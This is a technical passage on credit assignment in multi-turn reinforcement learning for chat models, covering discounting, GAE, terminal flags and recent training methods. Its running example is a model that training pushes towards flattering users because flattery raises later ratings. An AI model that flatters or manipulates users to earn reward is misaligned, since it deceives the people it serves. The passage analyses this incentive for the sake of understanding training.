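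The advice about sampling is at best half right as a diagnosis of what RLHF lacks. Training on single questions has no later turns to account for. For conversations, a trainer who followed the advice and changed nothing else would only move from the top-left cell of the table to the bottom-left one. Cai's formulas also show the difference in the multiplier, which matters more, but Cai emphasizes sampling.

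A later step in the same preprint makes the opposite error. Cai wrongly infers from the deterministic transitions of the token-level view that a trainer can maximise a surrogate over tokens directly, without the KL limit. The next state is certain once the token is known, but the policy draws the token at random, so changing the policy changes how often it reaches each partial reply. Suppose the two turns in the variant with corrections become two tokens of a single reply, with no user message between them. Every transition is then deterministic, but the surrogate value is still 1.429, while the true value is 0.700.

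### Gradients through activations

A context can also be fixed in its words but not in its activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, because these depend on θ. A transformer, the type of network behind current chat models, computes activations at every token and derives "keys" and "values" from them. Computations at later tokens use these keys and values through a mechanism called attention.

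*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) divides the training gradient at each position into a part that improves the prediction of the next token and a part that improves the keys and values that help predictions at later positions. This division exists in reinforcement learning too. *PrefixFlow* (2026), a paper on reusing computation across training examples that share the same opening text, shows that when the loss covers only the new reply, gradient still flows into the opening text through its keys and values.

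In per-turn training, the rating of the fifth reply changes how the network processes the text of the first. This effect is part of g_5, the gradient of the fifth reply's log-probability, so both the per-turn gradient and the full gradient include it. It does not credit the choice of the first reply's words. In the example of the user who reports a broken program, if the second reply earns a high rating, backpropagation (the procedure that computes these derivatives) can strengthen whatever processing of the opening message helped, such as working out which programming language the user probably has in mind, but this does not reward the model for having asked to see the code in its first reply.

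A trainer could also do the reverse, cutting the path through activations and multiplying each g_i by the reward-to-go. The model would then learn which first replies lead to well-rated second ones, but it would lose a direct incentive to prepare its internal computation for them.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured what the path through activations contributes to ordinary language modelling, in which a network learns to predict the next token of existing text. The paper distinguished two explanations for why a network's activations contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the network computes features that are useless for the next token because they will help later. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the next token happen to help later as well.

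To separate these, they imagined giving each position its own copy of the network's parameters. The gradient is then a sum of terms, each the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the parameters at position i. Terms with i = j improve the immediate prediction, and terms with i < j train earlier positions to prepare for later ones. Their "myopic training" removes the i < j terms. In practice, each position attends to keys and values computed from a detached copy of earlier positions' activations, which has the same numbers but passes no gradient back.

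They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, a two-layer network received a random number x and usually had to repeat it, but with probability p it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Such a network can easily compute each sine when its number arrives, but has difficulty computing ten at once. Ordinary training reduced the error, scaled by p, to between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopic training left it between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero. Networks trained the ordinary way learned to prepare even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed.

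The difference was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages. Its loss on held-out text was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not draw on earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In the Pythia family, however, the gap widened with size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest model they tried.

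These figures probably understate the effect in a current chat model. The passages were only 64 tokens long, far shorter than most conversations, and the Pythia runs began from networks that had already had ordinary training. Because the text was fixed in advance, the experiments can show how a network prepares for later text but not whether it would choose words to influence that text.

Later work makes even the narrower label harder to apply. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third, shared part to the direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient. The shared part arises because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at one position can appear at another where it has no immediate use, even if no gradient passes between them.

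Their toy tasks confirmed that blocking the path hurts performance. In one, networks with myopic training could not learn to find which tokens most often followed the token "A" earlier in the sequence, which takes two attention layers working together.

They then examined how a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello represents squares that don't affect the next move. Both the pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient had helped form this representation. The 95% interval for influence was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part. Cutting the gradient from later losses to earlier activations therefore removes one cause of this preparation for later moves but can leave a larger one in place.

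## How do discounting and returns change the credit an earlier turn receives?

The number that multiplies a reply's log-probability gradient can range from the reply's own rating alone to the undiscounted sum of every rating from that reply to the end of the conversation. Most reinforcement-learning code has a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards, which reduces the credit a reply gets for its later effects. How much credit remains also depends on whether the program applies γ once per turn or once per token, and on the critic and the episode boundaries, which can remove credit or restore it.

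### Discounting per turn

With a discount per turn, the multiplier for reply t is

r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … + γ^{H−t}·r_H.

Setting γ = 0 leaves only r_t, which gives the per-turn gradient, and γ = 1 gives the full gradient.

In the flattery example, flattery lowers the first rating by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.3. The difference in credit between flattery and a plain reply is therefore −0.1 + 0.3γ, and at p = 0.5 the expected update to θ1 is a quarter of that. The update is zero at γ = 1/3, so training discourages flattery below that value and encourages it above. At γ = 0.95 the update is +0.046, close to the undiscounted +0.05.

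The threshold rises with the delay. If the same benefit arrived ten turns later instead of one, the sign would change where γ¹⁰ = 1/3, at about γ = 0.90. Training with γ = 0.85 would then discourage flattery, although it encourages flattery when the benefit comes on the next turn.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aim to maximise the undiscounted total rating, but they use a discount γ to reduce noise, because ratings far in the future add a lot of randomness to each sample. They accept that the discount biases the update, and neither more data nor a better critic removes this bias. Their update also leaves out the factor γ^{t−1} that a discounted return would put on turn t. The next section discusses this omission.

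Discounting isn't always a good trade. In the noisy version of the flattery example, chance moves the second rating up or down by 0.5. A discount of γ = 0.5 halves the resulting noise in the update, but it also cuts the average update from +0.05 to +0.0125, so the average falls from a fifth of the size of the noise to a tenth. Discounting helps when distant ratings vary a lot for reasons that have little to do with the current reply. This is plausible in a long conversation but depends on the users.

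When a task gives one reward R at the end, a discount also reduces the credit that early replies get in longer conversations. Reply t of a conversation with T turns gets γ^{T−t}·R, so at γ = 0.95 the first reply of a successful attempt gets 0.81R if the attempt took five turns and 0.63R if it took ten. *ProCredit* (2026), which concerns agents that use tools over several turns, calls this a "length tax". Its experiments compared training at γ = 0.95 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Attempts under the discount were on average 9% shorter with a 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter with a 9-billion-parameter one. The final version of ProCredit uses γ = 1. In a chat where every turn earns a positive rating, extra turns add credit instead, and a discount only weakens the incentive to prolong the conversation.

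### Discounting per token

PPO for language models usually treats each token as a step, so γ applies once per token. The rating of a reply arrives at its last token. If the next reply ends L tokens later, its rating has a weight of γ^L relative to the current one. *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that the turn-level value equals the token-level value at the turn's final token if the turn's discount equals the token discount raised to the number of tokens in that turn.

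| γ per token | Weight after 100 tokens | Weight after 500 tokens | Weight after 2,000 tokens | Flattery's credit difference at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 | −0.098 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.14 | +0.082 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | +0.185 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |

A discount of 0.99 is far-sighted if applied once per turn. Applied per token, with 500 tokens between turns, it gives nearly the same result as per-turn training, whose credit difference is −0.1. The credit difference changes sign at about γ = 0.9978. These results fit Schulman and colleagues' rule of thumb that a discount drops effects arriving much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps later. At γ = 0.99 that horizon is 100 tokens, which is shorter than many single replies.

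The length of the replies matters as much as γ does. At γ = 0.99 per token, training encourages flattery when fewer than about 109 tokens separate the two ratings and discourages it when more do, so the same run could teach the model to flatter in short exchanges but not in long ones. Discounting per token also gives the model an incentive to bring about short replies. Suppose two opening replies earn the same rating and lead to second replies that both score 0.6, one after 100 tokens and the other after 500. At γ = 0.999 the second rating is discounted to 0.54 and 0.36 respectively, so the update favours the opening that leads to the shorter reply, even though no annotator expressed that preference.

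The problem grows with the length of the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the discount applies at every token, even γ = 0.9999 reduces the final reward's weight at the first token to about two in a million.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, conclude that token-level PPO over several turns needs γ = 1, since even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and training diverges. They find turn-level discounts easier to tune, and say that lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.95 only slightly affects the first turn. This understates the effect, since one of their tasks allows ten actions, and applying 0.95 nine times leaves the first turn with 63% of the final reward.

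Discounting shrinks the credit an earlier turn receives for later benefits but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 500 tokens, a later benefit outweighs an immediate cost only if it is about 150 times larger. But if annotators rated flattery and a plain reply equally at the first turn, there would be no immediate cost, and the remaining credit would slowly push the policy towards flattery, at about +0.0005 instead of +0.075.

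### Generalized advantage estimation

Sums of sampled ratings are noisy even with a discount, so PPO usually replaces part of the sum with the critic's prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues developed while training simulated robots to run and stand up, controls how large that part is. Let V(c) be the critic's estimate of the discounted future rating from context c. For each turn, the trainer computes a residual, which is the difference between what the critic predicted before the reply and what it predicts afterwards, counting the rating just received:

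δ_t = r_t + γ·V(c_{t+1}) − V(c_t).

The estimated advantage of reply t is a weighted sum of the residuals from that turn onward:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only δ_t remains, so the critic's estimate of the next context's value replaces all the later ratings. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the discounted sum of the actual ratings minus V(c_t). This estimate is noisy, but it is right on average even if the critic is bad.

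With an exact critic, λ = 0 is not the myopic setting, even though it uses only one actual rating. By definition, V(c_{t+1}) is the average of r_{t+1} + γ·V(c_{t+2}) when the current policy writes the reply, so δ_{t+1} averages zero in every context c_{t+1}, whatever reply led there. The same holds for every later residual, so multiplying them by any power of λ changes the noise in the advantage but not its average.

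In the flattery example with γ = 1, an exact critic assigns a value of 1.3 to the opening message, 0.9 to the context after flattery and 0.6 to the context after a plain reply. The first residual is 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.3 = +0.1 for flattery and 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.3 = −0.1 for a plain reply. The second residual averages zero in both cases.

If the critic has instead learned nothing about the effect of flattery and predicts 0.75 for every second-turn context, the first residual becomes −0.05 for flattery and +0.05 for a plain reply, which reflects only the first rating. The second residual is +0.15 or −0.15, and λ determines how much of it reaches the first reply.

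| Expected update to θ1 at γ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Critic that predicts 0.75 for every second turn | −0.025 | +0.0125 | +0.05 |
| Episode ends after each reply | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

For the critic that predicts 0.75 everywhere, the credit difference is −0.1 + 0.3γλ, so λ acts as a second discount. Schulman and colleagues likewise interpret λ as an extra discount on rewards that the critic has already adjusted. They found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because λ introduces far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

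Most real critics fall between the top two rows. If the critic has learned a fraction κ of the later difference between flattered and other users, the credit difference at γ = 1 is −0.1 + 0.3·(κ + λ(1 − κ)). At λ = 0, this has the same sign as the full gradient once the critic has learned more than a third of the later difference. A small λ therefore doesn't make training myopic if the critic learned from rewards in later turns, but the credit for those rewards then depends on how well the critic learned.

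This dependence is much stronger when the steps are tokens. With λ = 0.95 per token and 500 tokens between turns, the actual later rating has a weight below one in a hundred billion in the earlier reply's credit, even at γ = 1. Nearly all credit across turns then comes from the critic's predictions. If the critic has had little training on conversations, the run can be close to myopic despite having γ = 1.

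*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this decay by first computing the credit for a whole reply. Without discounting, the critic's predictions within a reply cancel, so the residuals of its tokens add up to the reply's rating plus the critic's value at the start of the next turn minus its value at the start of this one. GAE can then run over turns, with λ applied once per turn.

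They also measured where a critic's predictions change. In one run of a search agent, covering 2,048 attempts and 16,323 turns, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within an attempt. This fits the idea that most of the information about how a task will end arrives with the environment's response. But this is a single training run on search tasks, and a user's replies in ordinary chat may not be as informative to a critic.

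### What a terminal flag does

The last row of the table shows what happens when the trainer marks the end of each reply as the end of an episode. A terminal flag tells the code that nothing follows, and it does so in two places. It replaces γ·V(c_{t+1}) with zero in the residual, and it cuts the trace, meaning that Â_t no longer includes any later residual. What remains is

Â_t = r_t − V(c_t),

which is the per-turn gradient with a baseline. In the flattery example the critic learns to predict 0.55 for the opening message, so flattery gets −0.05 and a plain reply +0.05, whatever γ and λ are.

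The two effects can be separated. PyTorch's *generalized_advantage_estimate* takes a "done" flag, which cuts the trace, and an optional "terminated" flag, which removes the next value. The code can therefore treat an episode that ended differently from a recording that stopped before the episode did.

Cutting the trace alone does not remove credit for later turns, because the residual still contains γ·V(c_{t+1}), the critic's discounted estimate of the return after the reply. When Ren and colleagues divide credit among the tokens of a reply, they deliberately cut the trace at the end of the turn but keep the critic's value at the start of the next turn in the last token's residual.

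Removing the next value while continuing the trace across turns makes the advantage r_t − V(c_t) plus γλ times the next turn's r_{t+1} − V(c_{t+1}), and so on. If V predicts each context's expected rating exactly, the later terms average to zero and the update is myopic. If V instead predicts 0.75 for every second-turn context, the update at γ = λ = 1 is +0.05 again.

Suppose a trainer wants to credit each reply only for its own turn, but stores the replies of each conversation in sequence and forgets to flag each one as the end of an episode. At λ = 0, the first reply's residual then includes V(c_2). If the critic has so far learned only to predict the rating of the next reply, and gives 0.9 after flattery and 0.6 after a plain reply, the expected update at γ = 1 moves from −0.025 to +0.05. In a longer conversation, each reply would get credit for its own turn and the one after it.

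The credit then spreads further, because PPO code commonly builds the critic's training targets from the same advantages. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the old value estimate plus the advantage as the target. With the flag, that sum is r_t. Without it, at λ = 0, the sum is r_t + γ·V(c_{t+1}), so each round of training carries later ratings back one more turn, until V estimates the whole discounted return. Omitting the flag can therefore turn per-turn training into training on the discounted return, even with the same ratings, conversations and γ.

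If the trainer has shuffled the replies, the next context in memory belongs to an unrelated conversation, and its value doesn't depend on the reply. The mistake then adds noise to the update, but on average it gives no credit for later turns.

Training can also become myopic if a conversation is flagged as finished when it only reached the simulation's turn limit and the user would have continued. Chen and colleagues set the value after the last recorded position to zero, with limits of 15 or 50 turns depending on the task. That is reasonable when an agent that hasn't finished by the limit has failed. In chat training with a five-turn limit, the same choice would train the fifth reply as if the conversation always ended there.

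### How current multi-turn methods assign credit

Methods published since late 2025 differ mainly in how they calculate this multiplier. Most of their benchmarks are puzzles, shopping websites, household simulations or questions that need a search engine, and the reward usually comes once, at the end. Per-turn training is of little use with such a reward, so all of these methods credit earlier turns for later rewards. Their results show which ways of estimating that credit work well, but are little evidence about whether to give it when a chat model is trained on a rating for each turn.

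Multi-turn GRPO is the simplest case. The trainer samples a group of conversations from the same prompt, and conversation i contains S_i replies and ends with reward R_i. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version in which the trainer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards, weighting each conversation by S_i. Every token that the model wrote in conversation i gets the same advantage, (R_i − μ)/σ.

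Suppose one attempt succeeds in two turns with a reward of 1 and another fails after eight turns with a reward of 0. The weighted mean is 0.2 and σ is 0.4, so each token of the success gets +2 and each token of the failure gets −0.5. Without the weighting, they would get +1 and −1. Either way, the first reply gets full credit or blame for the outcome, so this training isn't myopic. But the credit is imprecise. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

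Using GRPO does not necessarily give earlier turns credit for later ratings. If the trainer samples several replies to one context and compares them by their own ratings, GRPO produces a rescaled per-turn gradient.

Token-level PPO runs GAE over all the tokens the model wrote, skipping those from the user or a tool. The first token of a reply directly follows the last token of the previous one, so credit flows across turns unless a flag stops it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from another common form of PPO, which copies the episode's final reward to the end of every reply and then runs GAE separately within each reply. This second form has an episode boundary after every turn, but it isn't myopic, because the copied reward reflects the effects of later turns.

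Turn-PPO, published in December 2025, treats the complete reply as the action and trains the critic to predict the return at the start of each turn. Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where a bad move can be irreversible.

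| Average reward | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's gains over token-level PPO are large on Sokoban and at most 0.03 on WebShop. Turn-PPO also clips the probability ratio of the whole reply instead of each token's, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. The best settings were γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, both applied per turn.

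A method can work at the level of turns without changing how it estimates credit. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) replace PPO's token ratios with a single ratio per turn, after a token-level run on search tasks collapsed around its 250th step. Tokens in a turn share their summed advantage, but GAE still estimates those advantages token by token. Whether a reply gets credit for later turns therefore still depends on the critic and the flags.

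*RTPO*, from August 2026, uses no critic. It records a complete conversation and trains the turns in reverse order. At each turn it restores the environment to its state before the reply, samples several replies and has the current model continue from each one to the end. The credit for a reply is the final reward of its continuation minus the average over its sibling replies. The paper's formula discounts the continuation by γ raised to the number of tokens in the turn, but its estimate is the final reward with no discount, so the two agree only if γ = 1.

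Training in reverse order, starting with the second turn, helps in the variant of the flattery example with corrections, where one large step on both habits led to a return of only 0.700. If each habit starts at 10%, this order first makes corrections more common. Once the model corrects more than about 22% of mistakes, flattery's credit turns negative, because continuations that begin with flattery then score badly. The model ends up replying plainly and correcting users, which gives a return of 1.4.

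This argument requires later behaviour to stay fixed while the earlier turns train, and the convergence proof in *RTPO* assumes the same by freezing the later policies. In practice, freezing means that later tokens contribute no further gradient. But the same network generates every reply, so an update to the first turn can still change the model's behaviour at the second.

Averaged over eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, accuracy was 61.7% for RTPO, 57.7% for SeeUPO, a turn-level competitor, and 53.7% for GRPO. RTPO's advantage over GRPO is 8 percentage points; the 21.5% improvement the paper reports is the difference between the two methods' gains over the untrained model. Part of RTPO's advantage comes from a separate fix that makes the context in training match the context the model saw when it wrote the reply. When every method had the full history, RTPO's credit scheme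 averaged 79.1% on four mathematics benchmarks, and the three competing methods scored between 74.7% and 78.2%. Credit assignment alone therefore seems to give a modest gain.

Using fresh continuations from the current model also scored higher than reusing continuations from the model at the start of training, by 5.8 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that search and use tools, and by 7 points on another search benchmark. It made no real difference on one benchmark with shorter searches. Credit for later turns always depends on which model is assumed to write the later replies, so outdated replies can make that credit wrong.

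VETTA, from October 2026, combines turn-level and token-level advantage estimates. Its critic predicts the return at the start of each turn with one output and at each token with another, and GAE runs separately on each. The trainer then subtracts the average token advantage within each reply, scales the remainder and adds it to the turn advantage. The turn-level estimate therefore sets the reply's average credit, and the token-level estimate only redistributes credit among its tokens.

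The discount is 0.95 per turn and 1 per token. The per-turn discount determines how much a reply's average credit reflects later turns. In a task that ends in success at turn 50, the final reward has a weight of 0.08 in the first reply's average credit. The undiscounted token branch doesn't restore the rest of that credit. When the only reward comes at the end and λ is 1 per token, every token in a reply has the same sampled return, so subtracting the average removes that return and leaves only differences between the critic's predictions.

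With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA solved 95.5% of tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO, and 76.0% in WebShop, compared with 74.8% for token-level PPO across turns. The gap was wider on Sokoban with a single final reward, where VETTA solved 84.9%, Turn-PPO 78.1%, token-level PPO 35.4% and GRPO 28.7%. Chen and colleagues measured the spread by sampling repeatedly from one trained model, not by repeating the training, so the differences of about one point could easily be due to chance. In their WebShop tests with a smaller model, adding the token advantages without subtracting their average reduced success from 72.8% to 55.0%, which suggests that how the two levels are combined matters.

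| Method | Credit for a reply | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn GRPO | The conversation's reward relative to its group, the same for every token | None |
| Token-level PPO across turns | GAE over all the tokens the model wrote | Per token, γ = λ = 1 recommended |
| Turn-PPO | GAE over complete replies | Per turn, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 |
| RTPO | Final reward of a fresh continuation, relative to its siblings | Per token in the formula, none in the estimate |
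| VETTA | GAE over replies, with a token-level adjustment that averages zero | Per turn, γ = λ = 0.95; per token, γ = λ = 1 |

### When is cross-turn credit exactly zero?

Two conditions have to hold in every case:

- The rating of a reply doesn't depend on later replies. A rating of the whole conversation that the trainer copies to each turn breaks this condition, even with an episode boundary after every reply. A rating based on the user's next message doesn't, although it does reward the model for influencing that message.
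- The baseline contains no ratings from later turns of the same conversation. Averaging over a conversation's own turns breaks this condition, with consequences that a later section covers.

Given both, the expected update gives a reply no credit for later turns under any one of these settings:

- The trainer multiplies each reply's gradient by that reply's own rating, with or without a baseline.
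- The trainer compares several replies to the same context on their own ratings only, as in single-turn GRPO.
- The discount per turn is zero, which removes both the critic's value of the next context and all later residuals.
- A terminal flag after every reply removes the next value and also cuts the trace.
- A flag removes the next value but leaves the trace running, and the critic predicts the expected rating in every context exactly. Any error that varies with the earlier reply lets credit through.

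## Is the per-turn update the gradient of any objective?

Setting the discount factor γ to zero reduces each reply's multiplier to its own rating, which gives the per-turn gradient. However, this is not the gradient of the discounted return at γ = 0. That return contains only the first rating, since every later one has a weight of zero, so its gradient would train only the first reply, whereas per-turn training updates every reply in the conversation.

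The difference comes from a factor that most reinforcement-learning code leaves out. With a discount per turn, the objective is

J_γ(θ) = E[ r_1 + γ·r_2 + … + γ^{H−1}·r_H ],

and its gradient is

∇J_γ(θ) = Σ_t E[ γ^{t−1} · g_t · Q_γ(c_t, y_t) ],

where g_t is the gradient of reply t's log-probability and Q_γ is the expected discounted sum of ratings from that reply onward. The discount appears twice. Inside Q_γ, it reduces the credit that a reply gets for later ratings. The outer factor γ^{t−1} reduces the whole update for a reply that comes late in the conversation. At γ = 0.95, the twentieth reply would have 38% of the first reply's weight. At γ = 0, the outer factor is 1 for the first reply and 0 for all the others.

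Practice keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one, which gives

F_γ(θ) = Σ_t E[ g_t · Q_γ(c_t, y_t) ].

At γ = 0, F_γ is the per-turn gradient. When γ is below 1, F_γ is generally not the gradient of any objective, although there are exceptions. If F_γ is a gradient at γ = 0, per-turn training at least performs gradient ascent on some other objective.

### Why trainers drop the outer factor

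According to Thomas and colleagues, algorithms typically drop the factor because keeping it or setting γ = 1 gives poor performance. They also object to the discounted objective itself because it favors good decisions in the opening state over good decisions later, so optimizing it sacrifices the later ones when a model can't do both. The same objection applies to chat, where a bad tenth reply hurts the user as much as a bad first one.

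Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots with PPO to find out why dropping the outer factor improves performance. They suggest that late steps help the network learn useful internal features, and that the outer factor wastes this data by shrinking the late updates. To test this idea, they built environments in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, so that late steps no longer resemble early ones. Keeping the factor worked better in these environments.

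The omission has caused a lot of confusion about what these algorithms maximise. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020, revised October 2026) reviews the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and TRPO. All eight leave out the outer factor, but only one of the accompanying papers points this out, and two others make false claims about which gradient their algorithms estimate.

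The appendix of *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) acknowledges the omission and proposes that the update optimises the discounted future reward from every state the agent visits, summed over all steps. Without the algorithm's bonus for randomness in the policy, this objective at γ = 0 is the sum of the expected ratings at every turn, which is the ordinary undiscounted return. The gradient of that return includes the context term, so the per-turn gradient can't be the gradient of this objective either.

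The same appendix claims that such updates optimise the average reward per step. Nota and Thomas, who found this passage in an earlier paper on the algorithm, consider the claim overstated. The analysis the appendix cites covers only tasks without episodes, and only under a particular condition.

### The update as a weighted sum

To find out whether any objective would do, Nota and Thomas first rewrite the update. Let V_γ(c) be the expected discounted sum of ratings from context c onward. Their lemma, with turns numbered from 1, is

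F_γ(θ) = Σ_c [ d_1(c) + (1 − γ) · Σ_{t≥2} d_t(c) ] · ∇V_γ(c).

Each context contributes the gradient of its own value, weighted by its frequency. For contexts after the opening message, that weight is multiplied by 1 − γ.

These weights are right because ∇V_γ(c) already includes updates to the replies that follow c, discounted by how far away they are. For the third reply at γ = 0.5, the value of the opening message contributes 0.25 of the update, the value of the second context contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the value of the third contributes 0.5. These sum to 1, so the third reply gets its full update, as it should without the outer factor. The contributions sum to 1 for every turn and every γ.

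At γ = 0, the value of a context is just the expected rating v(c) of the next reply, and every context has its full frequency as a weight:

F_0(θ) = Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · ∇v(c).

This is the per-turn gradient that the product rule gives when the context frequencies are held constant. Nota and Thomas's results about F_γ therefore apply directly to per-turn training on contexts from the current model.

### A test for gradients

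If an update F is the gradient of some smooth function f, its components are F_1 = ∂f/∂θ1 and F_2 = ∂f/∂θ2. Differentiating F_1 by θ2 then gives the same result as differentiating F_2 by θ1, because both are mixed second derivatives of f, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter when f is smooth. If the two cross-derivatives differ at some point, no such f exists around that point.

The per-turn gradient is at risk of failing this test because its weights depend on θ. Differentiating component j of F_0 by θ_i gives

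Σ_t Σ_c d_t(c) · ∂²v(c)/∂θ_i∂θ_j + Σ_t Σ_c ∂d_t(c)/∂θ_i · ∂v(c)/∂θ_j.

Swapping i and j leaves the first sum unchanged. The second multiplies the effect of parameter i on which contexts occur by the effect of parameter j on the ratings in those contexts, and it need not be symmetric.

Nota and Thomas prove, with a two-decision example, that the per-turn update may not be the gradient of any objective. As a conversation, the example starts with a user who reports a broken program without including the code. The model asks for the code with probability σ(θ1), and otherwise ends the conversation. This first reply is rated 0 in either case. If the conversation continues, the model fixes the program with probability σ(θ2) and is rated 1, and otherwise is rated 0. The expected return is σ(θ1)σ(θ2).

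Write σ′ for the derivative of σ. The two components of the per-turn gradient are

F_1 = 0 and F_2 = σ(θ1) · σ′(θ2).

The first is zero because both opening replies earn the same rating. The second contains σ(θ1) because the model only gets to practise fixing programs in conversations where it asked for the code. The cross-derivatives are

∂F_1/∂θ2 = 0 and ∂F_2/∂θ1 = σ′(θ1) · σ′(θ2).

Their difference, σ′(θ1)σ′(θ2), is positive for all finite parameter values. It is 0.0625 when both probabilities are one half. For other discounts it is (1 − γ)σ′(θ1)σ′(θ2), so the update isn't a gradient for any γ below 1.

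A round trip shows the problem without calculus. Start with the model asking 90% of the time and fixing 20% of the programs, and add up the gain that the per-turn gradient assigns to each change:

| Change | Gain according to the per-turn gradient |
|---|---|
| Fixing rises from 20% to 70% while asking stays at 90% | 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.45 |
| Asking falls from 90% to 10% | 0 |
| Fixing falls from 70% to 20% while asking stays at 10% | −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 |
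| Asking rises from 10% to 90% | 0 |
| Total | +0.40 |

The model is back where it started, but the gains add up to 0.40. If the update were the gradient of a fixed objective, the gains would add up to zero.

The variant of the flattery example with corrections also fails the test. In this variant, θ1 sets the probability p of flattery, and a second parameter sets the probability q of correcting the user's mistake. The rating of the first reply doesn't depend on q, so one cross-derivative is zero. The other is −0.9 · p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), because the rating advantage of correcting a mistake is smaller when more users have been flattered. The update fails the test whenever an earlier reply changes how much a later choice matters and different parameters control the two.

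### When an objective does exist

The theorem is about the expected update when the contexts come from the current policy and change along with it. An objective still exists in three common cases:

- conversations with one turn, where dropping the outer factor changes nothing
- contexts from a fixed dataset, where the asymmetric sum vanishes
- a single batch of PPO, whose surrogate objective has an ordinary gradient

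Nota and Thomas state the PPO exception explicitly, but it applies only within a batch, because each new batch has a new mix of contexts and therefore a new surrogate objective. Per-turn PPO optimizes a sequence of these objectives, and improving one can make the next one worse. The theorem also doesn't cover updates that reuse old data, rescale the gradient or add a bonus for randomness, but that doesn't show that those updates are gradients of any objective.

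Software can make it look as if there were a single objective. A trainer can write per-turn training as the maximisation of

Σ_t Σ_c stop(d_t(c)) · v(c),

where "stop" is a stop-gradient, an instruction to use a quantity's value but treat it as a constant when differentiating. The software then returns the per-turn gradient. But the value of this expression at any θ is simply the return J(θ), because the stop-gradient affects only the derivative. A trainer who plots it can see it fall even though every small step follows the gradient that the software computed.

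### Is it harmful not to follow a gradient?

The update does no harm in the two-decision example. Per-turn training raises σ(θ2) and leaves σ(θ1) unchanged, so the return rises towards σ(θ1). The model never learns to ask for the code, which is the usual limitation of myopic training. The update always points in the same direction as the gradient of σ(θ2), which is a valid objective, and only the step size depends on how often the model asks. With γ between 0 and 1, both components of the update are positive, so the model also learns to ask.

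In the variant with corrections, per-turn training steadily reduces flattery and, once flattery is rare enough, also makes corrections more common. The model ends up with the highest possible return, 1.4.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. If every state has its own parameters and any state can be the first, the update without the outer factor still reaches the best possible discounted return for any γ below 1. In some problems it does so faster than the exact gradient.

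This is weak reassurance for per-turn training. At γ = 0, a policy maximizes discounted return by picking the reply with the highest immediate rating in every context, which can work badly over a whole conversation. The conditions also don't hold for chat models, because a conversation can't open with a context from its fifth turn and a language model doesn't have separate parameters for each context.

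### An example with shared parameters

Nota and Thomas's other counterexample shares one parameter across all states and sets γ = 0. In a conversational version, a user might show the model a business plan, object to its comments, and later report how the plan turned out. At every turn, the model gives a candid reply with probability p = σ(θ) and an evasive one otherwise.

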